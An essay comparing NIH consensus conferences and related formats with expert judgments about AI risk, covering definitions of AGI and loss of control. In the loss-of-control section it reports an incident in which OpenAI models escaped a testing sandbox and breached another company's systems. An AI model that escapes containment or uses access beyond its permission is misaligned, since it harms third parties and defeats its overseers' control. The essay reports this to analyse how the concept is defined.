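# Structured consensus processes from medicine and technology assessment, and their use for judgments about AI risk

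## What a consensus process does, and why experts disagree about AI risk

In a structured consensus process, a group hears the evidence on a disputed question, deliberates under rules that the organisers set beforehand, and publishes its joint conclusions in a consensus statement. Medicine has used such processes since the 1970s to tell doctors which treatments the evidence supports. At the consensus development conferences run by the US National Institutes of Health, a panel of professionals and public representatives heard experts in public and wrote its statement within days. Technology assessment, the field that advises parliaments and the public on new technologies, adopted the idea in the 1980s, and in Denmark the organisers filled the panel with lay citizens. More recently, several groups have tried to produce joint statements about the risks of artificial intelligence.

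A poll is quicker than a consensus process and, on AI, much more common. The pollster asks each expert separately and adds up the answers, so nobody has to hear anybody else's reasons. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same surveys, the full automation of labour reaches even odds only in 2116. The dates are stale, but the 69-year gap is still instructive, because jobs are made up of tasks and one would expect the two events to lie close together. A pollster can record the gap but normally has no occasion to make the experts explain it.

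In a literature review, a few authors collect the published studies and weigh them. The reader learns what evidence exists, which is not the same as learning what the people in the field would jointly put their names to. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, builds an argument on this distinction: many people produce evidence about AI and a few bodies synthesise it, but no established process existed for forming agreement about it. (Bommasani wrote before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI.)

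An open letter is at least a joint text, but its drafters write it before others sign. A researcher who agrees with four of its five sentences must either sign the whole letter or not sign, and the list of names doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined.

### What every format has to settle

Whoever writes a panel's question influences what the panel produces. A panel asked whether advanced AI "poses a catastrophic risk" will write a very different text from one asked which tests a developer should run before releasing a model, even with the same members and the same evidence.

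The organisers of a consensus process also have to choose the panel. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau then picks authors for their expertise while balancing region, gender, institution and discipline, as Bommasani describes. Where a field has split into camps, the organisers can either look for a neutral panel, whose members have taken no public position on the question, or seat a balanced panel, with equal numbers of advocates from opposing sides. A neutral panel on AI risk may be hard to fill, because many experts have already taken public positions.

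The panel then needs witnesses and a rule about what counts as evidence. The UN-backed platform on biodiversity accepts Indigenous and local knowledge alongside peer-reviewed science. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that this makes the work more complex, because assessors have to reconcile different systems of knowledge.

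A consensus process also needs a way to measure agreement. Members can talk until nobody objects, vote, or use the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. IPCC authors argue towards a position that all of them can accept, rather than voting. Afterwards, 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Velasco and colleagues say that this step secures political buy-in but slows the work, and that governments may shape what the summary stresses or softens.

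If some people still disagree at the end, a panel can outvote them, let them publish a minority report (a signed text that appears with the main statement), or find wording vague enough for everybody to accept. Vague wording is the easiest kind of consensus to reach and the least useful, because the reader can no longer tell that anyone disagreed. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors who cannot agree use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they may set out rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

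### Three kinds of disagreement

What a panel can do about a dispute depends on what sort of dispute it is. Take two invented experts, Ada and Ben. A journalist asks both for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2045, and they happen to expect exactly the same things:

- 2% that humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI systems;
- 8% that an attack or accident involving AI kills more than a million people, after which societies recover;
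- 90% that nothing so bad happens.

Ada answers 10% because she counts a million deaths, or anything worse, as a catastrophe. Ben answers 2% because he counts only outcomes that humanity cannot undo. The journalist writes that experts differ by a factor of five. A pollster who averaged their answers would publish 6%, but neither of them gives that probability to anything on the list.

In a definitional disagreement like this one, people answer differently because they mean different things by a key term. No experiment would change Ada's or Ben's answer, but a chair could resolve the disagreement in minutes by asking each of them what they were counting.

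The headline made it look like a factual disagreement, which more evidence about the world could settle. Suppose Carla puts the probability of the event with a million deaths at 25%, because she thinks the filters that stop people misusing AI models are easy to get around. Tests of the filters might lead her to lower her estimate, or Ada and Ben to raise theirs.

A value disagreement is about how much weight harms, benefits or rights deserve. Ada and Ben could agree on a definition and a risk estimate of 2%, and still disagree about whether that risk justifies delaying systems that might speed up medical research. A panel can describe both positions, but no study will show which is right.

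Disagreements can't always be sorted cleanly. Ben may reserve "catastrophe" for irreversible loss because he thinks such loss matters far more than anything else, in which case his definition reflects a value judgment. A chair who dismissed the dispute as semantics would miss what Ben cares about.

### One system, several verdicts: artificial general intelligence

Real experts do what Ada and Ben do. The best-documented case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as an AI as capable as a human in all areas. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

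*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that can be scored: an AI system counts as AGI if the breadth and depth of its mental abilities at least equal those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things. A system that got zero there and full marks on everything else would score 90% and would not count as AGI, however much paid work it could do.

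An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. It might outperform people at most jobs with the help of external notes and databases and still fail the memory tests. It might also match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities but be no use as a surgeon or a tax lawyer, since Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how. Other definitions use different criteria. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle-like benchmarks, wrote in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human".

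Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against the main families of AGI definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions that measured task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how far AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves some caution. But it seems safe to conclude that the answer depends on the definition, because events soon showed the same thing.

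In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The reactions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) differ in kind. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra cannot. This is a factual prediction, but it counts against Brockman's claim only if AGI means matching all human abilities, which OpenAI's charter does not require. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the charter's definition, because what counts as "economically valuable" depends on what a society chooses to reward, and she asked why economic value should set the threshold at all. Her disagreement is partly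 about values. She also argued that no definition of AGI was stable enough to establish whether it had arrived.

Even test scores depend on such choices, because people have to decide which setup counts as "the system". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra on one benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

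### The clause that depended on the word

For some years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter is too loose for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different one, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a highly capable system that lost money would not count as AGI.

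In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. This was a small consensus process with high stakes, but the announcement left most of its design open. It named no panellists, gave no test for them to apply and did not promise that their reasons would be published. It did establish that OpenAI, which stood to gain from a positive verdict, would be the one to raise the question.

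The arrangement lasted about six months, and the panel apparently never had a declaration to verify. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27 Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied. In September reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from the technology site The New Stack.

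The two companies dealt with a disagreement over a definition by replacing the term with dates and a sum of money. This is often sensible, and a panel on AI risk can do something similar by asking for the probability of a described event instead of the probability of "catastrophe". But in this case the clause was meant to tie the payments to what the AI can do, and the new terms no longer do that.

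### Loss of control

Deleting the term is harder when it names the danger itself. "Loss of control" appears in laws, company policies and expert surveys, and three publications from 2025 give it three different meanings:

- Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), use it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
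- The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) mean the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), grade it by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

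A recent incident shows how these definitions differ. In July 2026, according to Axios, it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody was reliably directing the models at the time, so one can argue that the risk had already materialised under the European wording. Under Bengio and colleagues' wording, the incident counts only if there was no clear way to bring the models back, a far higher bar. Stix and colleagues would presumably place it somewhere below "strict". Two experts who agree about the incident could therefore answer "it has happened" and "1%" when asked for the probability of loss of control by 2030. The wording also has practical effects, because companies that sign the European code undertake to assess this risk, and the definition helps determine what they look for.

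### Credible and contestable

A consensus statement is credible if outsiders have reason to trust it, given who made it, how they made it, and what evidence they used. Bommasani uses "credible" more narrowly, for agreement among experts that rests on evidence, comes out of an inclusive process and is free of outside coercion. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, adds that lay people need grounds to believe that the experts are not only knowledgeable but also disinterested and responsive to criticism. She warns that even then, the consensus is not certain to be correct.

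A statement is contestable if its claims, reasons and dissents are open enough for an outsider to challenge a particular point and get an answer.

Publishing its reasoning often makes a group more credible, but a group can also have some credibility without doing so. A panel of eminent people with no stake in the outcome could meet in private and announce only whether a system is AGI. Outsiders would have some reason to believe the panel, even though they could not examine its reasoning. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned could have worked this way. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, published their tasks, weights and scores, so anyone can object to the 10% for memory storage and calculate the total without it. But they presumably came together because they liked the approach, and they did not have to persuade anyone who rejects psychological testing as a yardstick for machines.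 Readers who cannot judge the details therefore have less reason to defer to them.

Some design choices also trade one quality for the other. Private deliberation shields members from lobbying and lets them change their minds without embarrassment, but it hides the reasons outsiders would want to test. Line-by-line approval gives governments grounds to accept a summary, but someone who reads only the finished text cannot tell which wording came from scientists and which from diplomats. A lack of openness does particular damage when the dispute is about definitions, because a reader who does not know whether a panel used Ada's definition or Ben's cannot tell whether she disagrees with it.

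## The NIH Consensus Development Program, 1977 to 2013

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, launched its Consensus Development Program in 1977. New drugs, scanners and operations were spreading quickly, health costs were rising, and Congress wanted to limit the spread of treatments that did not work. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, thought the research community should take more responsibility for judging new treatments. By 2013 the program's panels had written more than 160 consensus statements, and organisers in many other countries, including Denmark, had copied the format.

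NIH had no power to tell doctors how to treat their patients, and its administrators did not want to appear to claim any. *Lost in Translation* (Olszewski, 2018) describes them as looking for a middle ground between changing medical practice and respecting doctors' professional autonomy. A consensus statement therefore had to work mainly by persuasion, so it was important that doctors trusted the people who wrote it.

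### How a conference worked

Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* (1990), describes the procedure as it stood in the late 1980s. A topic had to meet four criteria:

- It mattered to the health of many people.
- Scientists disagreed about it, or doctors' practice lagged behind what scientists knew.
- There was enough evidence to answer the questions.
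- Technical evidence could clarify it, so that the outcome would not depend mainly on the panelists' impressions or value judgments.

In other words, NIH wanted factual disagreements and tried to screen out value disagreements before a panel met.

Planning usually took 12 to 15 months. One small committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the panel's future chair drafted the questions, drew up the programme, and recommended both the speakers who would present the evidence and the panelists who would judge it.

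Most panels got four to six questions about how well a treatment worked, what its risks were, which patients should have it, and what researchers should study next. In 2002, for example, a panel on hepatitis C had to say how the disease develops, how doctors should diagnose and monitor it, which therapy works best, which patients need treatment, and how patients can avoid infecting others. The guidelines called for questions worded to make it clear whether the panel had reached consensus.

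According to Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, a panel had 10 to 15 members, including researchers, practising clinicians, specialists in statistics or epidemiology, and representatives of the public such as ethicists, lawyers or patients. Federal employees could not serve. NIH staff searched the literature to make sure that no candidate had published a position on the topic. Panelists received a literature search about three months before the conference and summaries of the talks at least one month before. The chair gave each question to a subgroup, which brought an outline answer to a meeting the day before the conference.

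For a day and a half, experts then gave public talks of 15 to 30 minutes, with about half an hour of discussion for every hour of talks. Both the panelists and the audience, which ranged from 200 to 1,100 people, could question them. The panel began drafting on the first evening. On the second evening, it met in closed session until it had a statement. NIH staff sat in to check figures and to keep the panel from addressing recommendations to particular people or agencies.

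On the third morning, the chair read the draft aloud and the audience proposed changes. The panel withdrew to revise the text and met the press that afternoon. In *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public*, Debray studied the recording of this stage at the hepatitis C conference. The panel had finished its draft at about 3:30 a.m., and the audience made more than 50 comments on it. Speakers challenged figures they thought too low or too old, pointed to missing studies, and objected to the wording of particular sentences. Some of their points changed the final text. Most of the speakers were academics, and Debray identified only one who spoke for patients.

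A panelist who could not accept the text could add a minority opinion. The National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* reports that panels had used this option only twice by 1990. That is very few for a program that chose its topics partly because experts disagreed about them. Panelists without a public position may have had less to argue about, or they may have been too tired to argue. Agreement can also come from weak wording. Drummond Rennie warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981 that the statements might become "bland generalities that represent the lowest common denominator of a debate".

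### Neutral panels and a slower variant

NIH had also tried balanced panels, but gave them up because discussions among the advocates tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate", as Jacoby put it (quoted in Baratz). A panelist who represents one side cannot concede a point without letting that side down, and the panel has no undecided members for either side to persuade. Members of a neutral panel could change their minds without harming their reputations.

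The people who knew most about a treatment had usually published on it, so the neutrality rule kept them off the panel and NIH could invite them only as speakers. The literature search also could not detect assumptions shared by a whole profession, and critics complained of panels "stacked in favor of the clinical status quo". NIH did not always follow its own rule, either. Jacoby reports that several chairs were researching the topic in question or had taken sides on it.

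A neutral panel depends above all on the speakers it hears. If the panelists do not know the field and the planners invite only speakers who share one view, the panel may reach a one-sided conclusion in good faith.

NIH's child health institute ran a slower version that reduced this dependence. Its panel first met 12 to 18 months before the conference, read the results of an extensive literature search, and wrote a draft report with full references. The institute circulated the draft widely and invited written comments. At the public conference, the panel presented a summary and heard criticism and new data before going into closed session to write its statement. It then revised the long report to match the statement. By Baratz's figures, such a conference cost $275,000, more than twice as much as a standard one.

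The extra money made the child health panel's draft much easier to challenge. Critics could take it home, look up the references and send in a written objection to a particular claim. At a standard conference, critics first heard the draft on the last morning and had to find its weak points on the spot, while competing with everyone else in the queue to speak.

### What the evaluators measured

RAND, an American research institute, investigated whether the statements changed what doctors did. Its researchers reviewed the records of 2,770 patients in ten hospitals in Washington State and checked their care against 12 recommendations. These came from four panels, on breast cancer surgery, hormone-receptor tests for breast tumours, caesarean births and coronary bypass surgery. Sox, in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, gives the share of cases in which doctors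 followed four of the recommendations during three one-year periods:

| Recommendation | Year starting 24 months before the conference | Year starting 12 months before | Year starting 9 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test every primary breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women who have had a caesarean try for a vaginal birth | 6% | 11% | 29% |
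| X-ray the coronary arteries of patients with unstable angina on first admission | 14% | 29% | 24% |

Of these four, the conference had a measurable effect only on the receptor tests, and most of that rise came before the panel met. The figure for vaginal births rose steeply after the conference, but the researchers could not separate this from a trend already under way. Across all the recommendations, practice changed more slowly after the conferences than before them. In the final period, doctors followed 6 of 11 recommendations in fewer than half of cases.

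The study covered one state and had no control group of unexposed hospitals, because the statements circulated nationally. It cannot rule out a small or delayed effect. But if the conferences had changed practice much within two years, these records would probably have shown it.

RAND's full evaluation, by Kanouse, Brook and colleagues (1989), in *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*, also looked at doctors' knowledge and attitudes. According to Baratz, they found that the 1980 caesarean conference had reached doctors better than most conferences because it dealt with care that doctors already considered a problem and brought scattered knowledge together. They advised NIH to find out what doctors were doing before it chose a topic. Jacoby gives examples of panels that came late. Hospitals had already settled how they used CAT scanning when a panel assessed it in 1981,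 and many clinicians had already given up radical mastectomy when panels discussed it in 1979 and 1980.

Whether doctors follow a recommendation is weak evidence of whether it is right. The philosopher Miriam Solomon pointed out in 2007 that nobody had ever assessed the accuracy of the program's conclusions, for instance by comparing them with those of non-neutral panels.

Paul Wortman and his colleagues at the University of Michigan examined the procedure at eight conferences. Their study, published in 1988, found selection bias in both the questions and the panelists. According to Baratz's summary, the questions tended to reflect the concerns of NIH staff, the participants came from a fairly narrow part of the biomedical community, and many of them already knew someone at NIH.

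*Consensus Development in Biomedicine* (Markle and Chubin, 1987) gives figures from an earlier report by the same team on conferences held between 1980 and 1982. Of the 84 questions put to panels, three were about economics, one was about ethics, one was about law, and the rest were technical. Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Medical School each had somebody at more than half of the conferences. Seven of 12 panels included a specialist from outside medicine, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, but five of those seven panels received only technical questions.

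### The science court and the cholesterol panel

Jacoby had worked in the NIH office that ran the conferences. In his view, their weaknesses came from parts of an earlier idea that NIH had decided to leave out. In the 1970s a task force of a presidential advisory group proposed a "science court" for disputes in which a policy decision turned on contested facts. It would have worked like this:

1. Government agencies propose disputes, and people outside government choose which ones to hear. An agency that is party to a dispute may not pay for the hearing.
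2. Each side gets a case manager, whom the court finds by public advertisement.
3. Scientists of unusual ability, with no obvious connection to the dispute, serve as judges. The case managers may check the proposed names for prejudice.
4. Each case manager reduces that side's case to a list of factual statements, and the opponent accepts or challenges each of them.
5. A mediator tries to bring the two sides to agreement on the challenged statements.
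6. Whatever remains in dispute goes to a hearing, where the case managers may cross-examine each other.

Fredrickson had the science court in mind when he conceived the NIH program. NIH kept the impartial judges but dropped the case managers, the lists of claims and the cross-examination. Speakers gave talks as they would at any scientific meeting, and nobody was assigned to look for flaws in them. NIH also chose the topics and paid for the conferences itself, although it had often funded the research under discussion.

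Jacoby uses the 1984 conference on cholesterol and heart disease to show what followed. The panel recommended that all Americans over the age of two eat less fat, less saturated fat and less cholesterol. One of its main pieces of evidence was a trial that compared a cholesterol-lowering drug with a placebo in middle-aged men at high risk. The drug group had 24% fewer deaths from coronary heart disease and 19% fewer non-fatal heart attacks than the placebo group. Deaths from all causes were only slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

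Basing the panel's advice on this trial requires at least three inferences: from a drug to a diet, from high-risk men to women and children, and from fewer heart attacks to better health overall. The panel also relied on comparisons between populations and on studies of migrants, which linked high cholesterol to heart disease. But the medical researcher Edward Ahrens called its conclusions "unjustifiable extrapolations" from the clinical trials. Michael Oliver, another critic, argued that the panel had too little time and was biased against cholesterol, and that consensus should not be forced on such a controversial subject. He would have preferred a small group of experts working for two years.

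The critics complained that the panel had gone further than its evidence, which they could argue without showing that the diet was harmful or even useless. A science court would have been well suited to testing this complaint. An opposing case manager could have accepted the claim about high-risk men, challenged the one about children, and left a record of what the evidence did and did not support. Jacoby writes that opponents of cholesterol lowering were inadequately represented among the speakers. But in 1985, he and a colleague had answered criticism of the conference on behalf of the NIH office and insisted that its panels were strictly neutral. Both statements could be true, since a neutral panel does not necessarily hear both sides.

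Jacoby's comparison does favor the court, because he sets the recorded failures of a working program against a plan that existed only on paper. Cross-examination might have rewarded the better debater, but it would not necessarily have led to the kind of quarrel that ruined the balanced panels, because the court's design left the decision to people other than the advocates.

### The question about aspirin

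A court of this kind can test only the claims put to it. Reye's syndrome is a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver, mostly affecting children recovering from a viral infection. Researchers suspected that aspirin was linked to it, and for parents that link was the most useful thing a panel could have discussed. The planners of NIH's conference on the syndrome left the question out because they thought science could not answer it yet.

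The audience raised the aspirin link anyway, some panelists were also worried about it, and the panel added a brief section on aspirin to its statement. Within a year the Centers for Disease Control made what Wortman and his colleagues call a "fairly definitive statement" on the link.

The planners had followed their own rules by choosing questions that the available evidence could answer. These rules keep a panel from speculating, but they also allow it to say nothing about a danger while the evidence is still coming in. The panel could instead have described the suspicion, said how strong the evidence was, and told parents what they might do in the meantime. The public session partly made up for the omission, but only because enough people in the room knew what was missing.

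### Two verdicts on the liver transplant conference

Jacoby cites the 1983 conference on liver transplants as a success, while Markle and Chubin cite it as a prime example of what was wrong with the program.

The American surgeon Thomas Starzl and his team transplanted livers into 170 patients between 1963 and 1979, and 32% of them survived for a year. With cyclosporine, a new drug against organ rejection, one-year survival rose to 70%, though this figure came from only 40 transplants. The first year of treatment cost at least $230,000, and Medicare, the government insurance scheme, did not pay for experimental procedures. The word "experimental" therefore had financial consequences, much as "AGI" later did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

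Markle and Chubin reconstructed the preparations from letters and interviews. The NIH institute responsible for liver disease opposed a consensus conference. Its acting director argued that surgeons had too little experience with the new drug, and that merely holding a conference would imply that the operation was ready for wide use. The Surgeon General and several members of Congress wanted the government to start paying for the operation. In June 1982 a planning group that included Starzl and a leading British transplant surgeon voted unanimously to go ahead. The group wrote seven questions, none of which covered how doctors should select patients or whether the benefits justified the cost.

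At the conference, Harvey Fineberg of Harvard raised the excluded matters. He asked how transplants compared with ordinary care in length of life, quality of life and cost, and proposed a randomised trial to find out. Panelists dismissed the trial as unethical. A member of a hospital ethics board said from the floor that surgeons should not decide alone whether to operate on young children. The organisers questioned her credentials as she left the hall, and she had to clarify her position in front of the audience.

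The panel concluded that transplantation "deserves broader application", at a limited number of centres and with continuing evaluation. It also admitted that critically important information was missing or too incomplete to interpret.

Jacoby praises the conference because Medicare needed an answer, the panelists received a careful analysis of the evidence well in advance, the speakers represented both sides, and Medicare decided to pay soon after the statement appeared. Markle and Chubin call the outcome "a foregone conclusion". They argue that cost and fairness, the reasons for holding the conference, influenced the panel without anyone discussing them openly.

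Jacoby largely applies a different standard from Markle and Chubin. He judges a conference by whether it helped someone make a decision on time, and this one did. Markle and Chubin care about who set the agenda and what they kept off it. A statement can give Medicare the answer it needs and still leave out much of what the decision depended on. Jacoby criticised other panels for ignoring cost and quality of life, so by his own standards he should have criticised this one too.

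They also disagree on the factual question of whether the panel heard both sides. Markle and Chubin have the better evidence, because they describe what the speakers said. The British physician Sheila Sherlock, who preferred treatment without surgery, offered only a mild dissent and endorsed the operation as no longer experimental. But "foregone conclusion" seems too strong, because the panel did not give the operation's supporters everything they wanted, and its remarks about missing information echoed the doubts of NIH's own specialists.

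In 1990 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, proposed a remedy for the narrow agendas. In *Recommendations for Program Structure*, it advised NIH either to widen the conferences to cover economic, social and ethical matters or to convene a second panel to deal with them. The committee also wanted statements to include well-reasoned minority opinions, or a note that there were none.

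Some panels had already tried another way of handling values. At six conferences between 1984 and 1986, analysts modeled the decision that doctors faced. They listed the possible treatments and outcomes, estimated each outcome's probability, assigned it a value, and then varied the assumptions to see whether the best choice changed. An outsider can accept such a model's probabilities and reject its values, or the reverse. Some panels used their models to answer challenges from the audience. Others made little use of them, and one NIH coordinator thought the exercise had added nothing.

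### Had the experts already agreed?

In 2007, Solomon raised a more basic objection, that the conferences could not resolve scientific controversies because they usually took place after the controversies were over. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* (Kosolosky and Van Bouwel, 2014) quotes her conclusion that the conferences "miss the intended window of epistemic opportunity".

One of her examples is the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. By then the important trials were complete, and researchers and many prominent clinicians agreed that patients with ulcers needed antibiotics. Her other example is the 2002 conference on hepatitis C, which in her view repeated what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended the year before. She concluded that a conference was mainly an effective way to publicise an existing agreement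 and lend it authority.

She also doubted that the format deserved its reputation for objectivity. Neutral panels had some protection against commercial pressure, government pressure and the panelists' loyalty to their own research, but they could still be swayed by the order of the speakers, a forceful presentation, pressure from colleagues or lack of sleep. She thought a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically, would be faster and could be considered similarly free from bias.

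The NIH's own rules partly support her. A topic needed a solid base of evidence before planning could start, and planning then took a year. John Ferguson, the program's longtime director, wrote in 1993 that the organisers often knew the likely outcome. In the program's last years, the NIH's *FAQs* described the typical topic as one with strong evidence that had not yet reached everyday practice.

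Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that a panel has to produce more than agreement among specialists. They compare its task to drawing a metro map, which gets distances wrong but shows passengers how to reach their station. A panel likewise has to answer the questions that doctors and patients have. The ulcer panel recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. For infected people without ulcers, it found the evidence too weak to recommend treatment and called for further trials. The hepatitis C panel compared treatments with each other, whereas a drug can win FDA approval by doing better than a placebo. They add that the public sessions let outsiders challenge the experts, which a meta-analysis does not.

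Neither example is as clear as its author needs it to be. The panel's caution about people without ulcers does not contradict Solomon, who had claimed agreement only about patients with ulcers, but it does show that a panel can usefully tell doctors where the agreement ends. On hepatitis C, Kosolosky and Van Bouwel understate what the FDA had done. As Debray points out, the agency's notice already covered using the drug ribavirin with interferon and mentioned a newer form of interferon. The panel did add a ranking, with ribavirin plus the newer interferon first, but it took that ranking from trials that others had run.

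Solomon therefore seems right that these two panels did not discover anything, though they also seem to have done more than repeat what everybody knew, as her critics say. Her account fits other conferences less well. In 1983 NIH's own liver specialists thought it too early for a verdict, and in 1984 experts openly disagreed about cholesterol. Those panels met while the questions were still open, and critics attacked both of their statements, as they did the mammography panel's in 1997. Experts are nowhere near agreement about AI risk, so the ulcer conference is a poor guide to how a panel on AI would fare, and the cholesterol conference is probably a better one.

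### Why NIH ended the program

NIH held roughly six consensus conferences a year up to 1993, but only about one a year in the program's last years. By then, outside centres prepared a systematic review of the evidence for each conference, so the panel no longer had to organise the literature by itself. NIH did not update the consensus statements, and classed those more than five years old as historical.

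NIH formally retired the program in 2013. The NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* gives the official explanation that few organisations reviewed medical evidence in 1977 and many do now. Its examples include the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, and the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews. NIH did not cite RAND's results or the complaints about bias as reasons.

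The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Solomon's point that a good review leaves a panel with less to do. But a systematic review does not replace the last morning of a conference, when anyone in the hall could object to the draft before it became final. Debray notes that none of nine similar programs in other countries had adopted that step. NIH's successor program, Pathways to Prevention, identifies gaps in medical research, which consensus panels used to address as their last question.

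## The 1997 mammography conference and its minority report

The first NIH consensus conference, in 1977, dealt with mammography, the use of X-rays to find breast cancer in women who have no symptoms. In January 1997 another NIH panel considered a question doctors still disagreed about, whether all women should have regular mammograms from the age of 40 or only from 50. Trials had shown that screening cut deaths from breast cancer by about a third among women aged 50 to 69, but the results for women in their forties were much less clear.

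The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, had already reversed its advice once. The Cancer Letter's *Five decades of controversy over mammography for younger women* recounts that NCI and about 20 other organisations recommended in 1987 that women start screening at 40. In 1992 a Canadian trial found no benefit for women in their forties, and radiologists replied that the randomisation must have been flawed. NCI dropped its advice at the end of 1993, although its advisory board had voted 14 to 1 for a delay. Members of Congress summoned NCI officials to explain themselves.

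In 1996, Swedish researchers reported fewer deaths among screened women in this age group. Richard Klausner, NCI's new director, asked for a consensus conference, and another NIH office chose the panel so that nobody could accuse NCI of bias.

### Eight trials and a draft finished at 3:15 a.m.

The panel had 12 members, including cancer doctors, radiologists, epidemiologists and patient representatives. According to CancerNetwork, it excluded anyone who had written about the topic, as was usual, and anyone with a financial stake in the answer. The panel heard 32 experts in front of an audience of 1,100.

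NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997) draws its main evidence from eight randomised trials that began between 1963 and 1982. In the first seven years, the trials showed no statistically significant difference in breast cancer deaths between women offered screening and women not offered it. A difference emerged only after ten years or more, when deaths were an estimated 16% lower in the screened groups. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 28%.

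Few women die of breast cancer in their forties, so a 16% reduction prevents few deaths per 10,000 women. The panel put the risk at 0.3%, or 30 women in 10,000, and 16% of 30 is about five. It estimated that regularly screening 10,000 women would extend between 0 and 10 lives, or roughly one life for every 2,500 women. In *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Klausner (1997) used almost the same percentage to calculate that more than 1,600 lives would be saved among women diagnosed that year. That total is useful to a government, but the panel's figure is more useful to a woman deciding whether to be screened.

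The cause of the reduction was also unclear. Many women in the trials were in their late forties when they started and kept having mammograms after 50, so the later mammograms may have saved some of the lives. Other flaws could have hidden part of the benefit. Some women in the screened groups never had a mammogram, some in the control groups had one elsewhere, and the X-ray equipment was old.

The panel weighed this against the false alarms and missed cancers. Radiologists read about 10% of screening mammograms as abnormal, and as many as 3 in 10 women who began annual screening at 40 would have an abnormal result within ten years. Every eight biopsies in this age group found, on average, one invasive cancer and one ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a growth confined to the milk ducts that may or may not spread. Mammograms also missed up to a quarter of invasive cancers in this group, compared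 with a tenth in older women.

The panel finished its draft at 3:15 a.m. on the last day, and its chair, the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, read it aloud at nine. The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997) describes people lining up ten deep at the microphones before Gordis finished. They questioned the panel for an hour and a half. One radiologist said the document would be "fraudulent" unless the panel corrected it.

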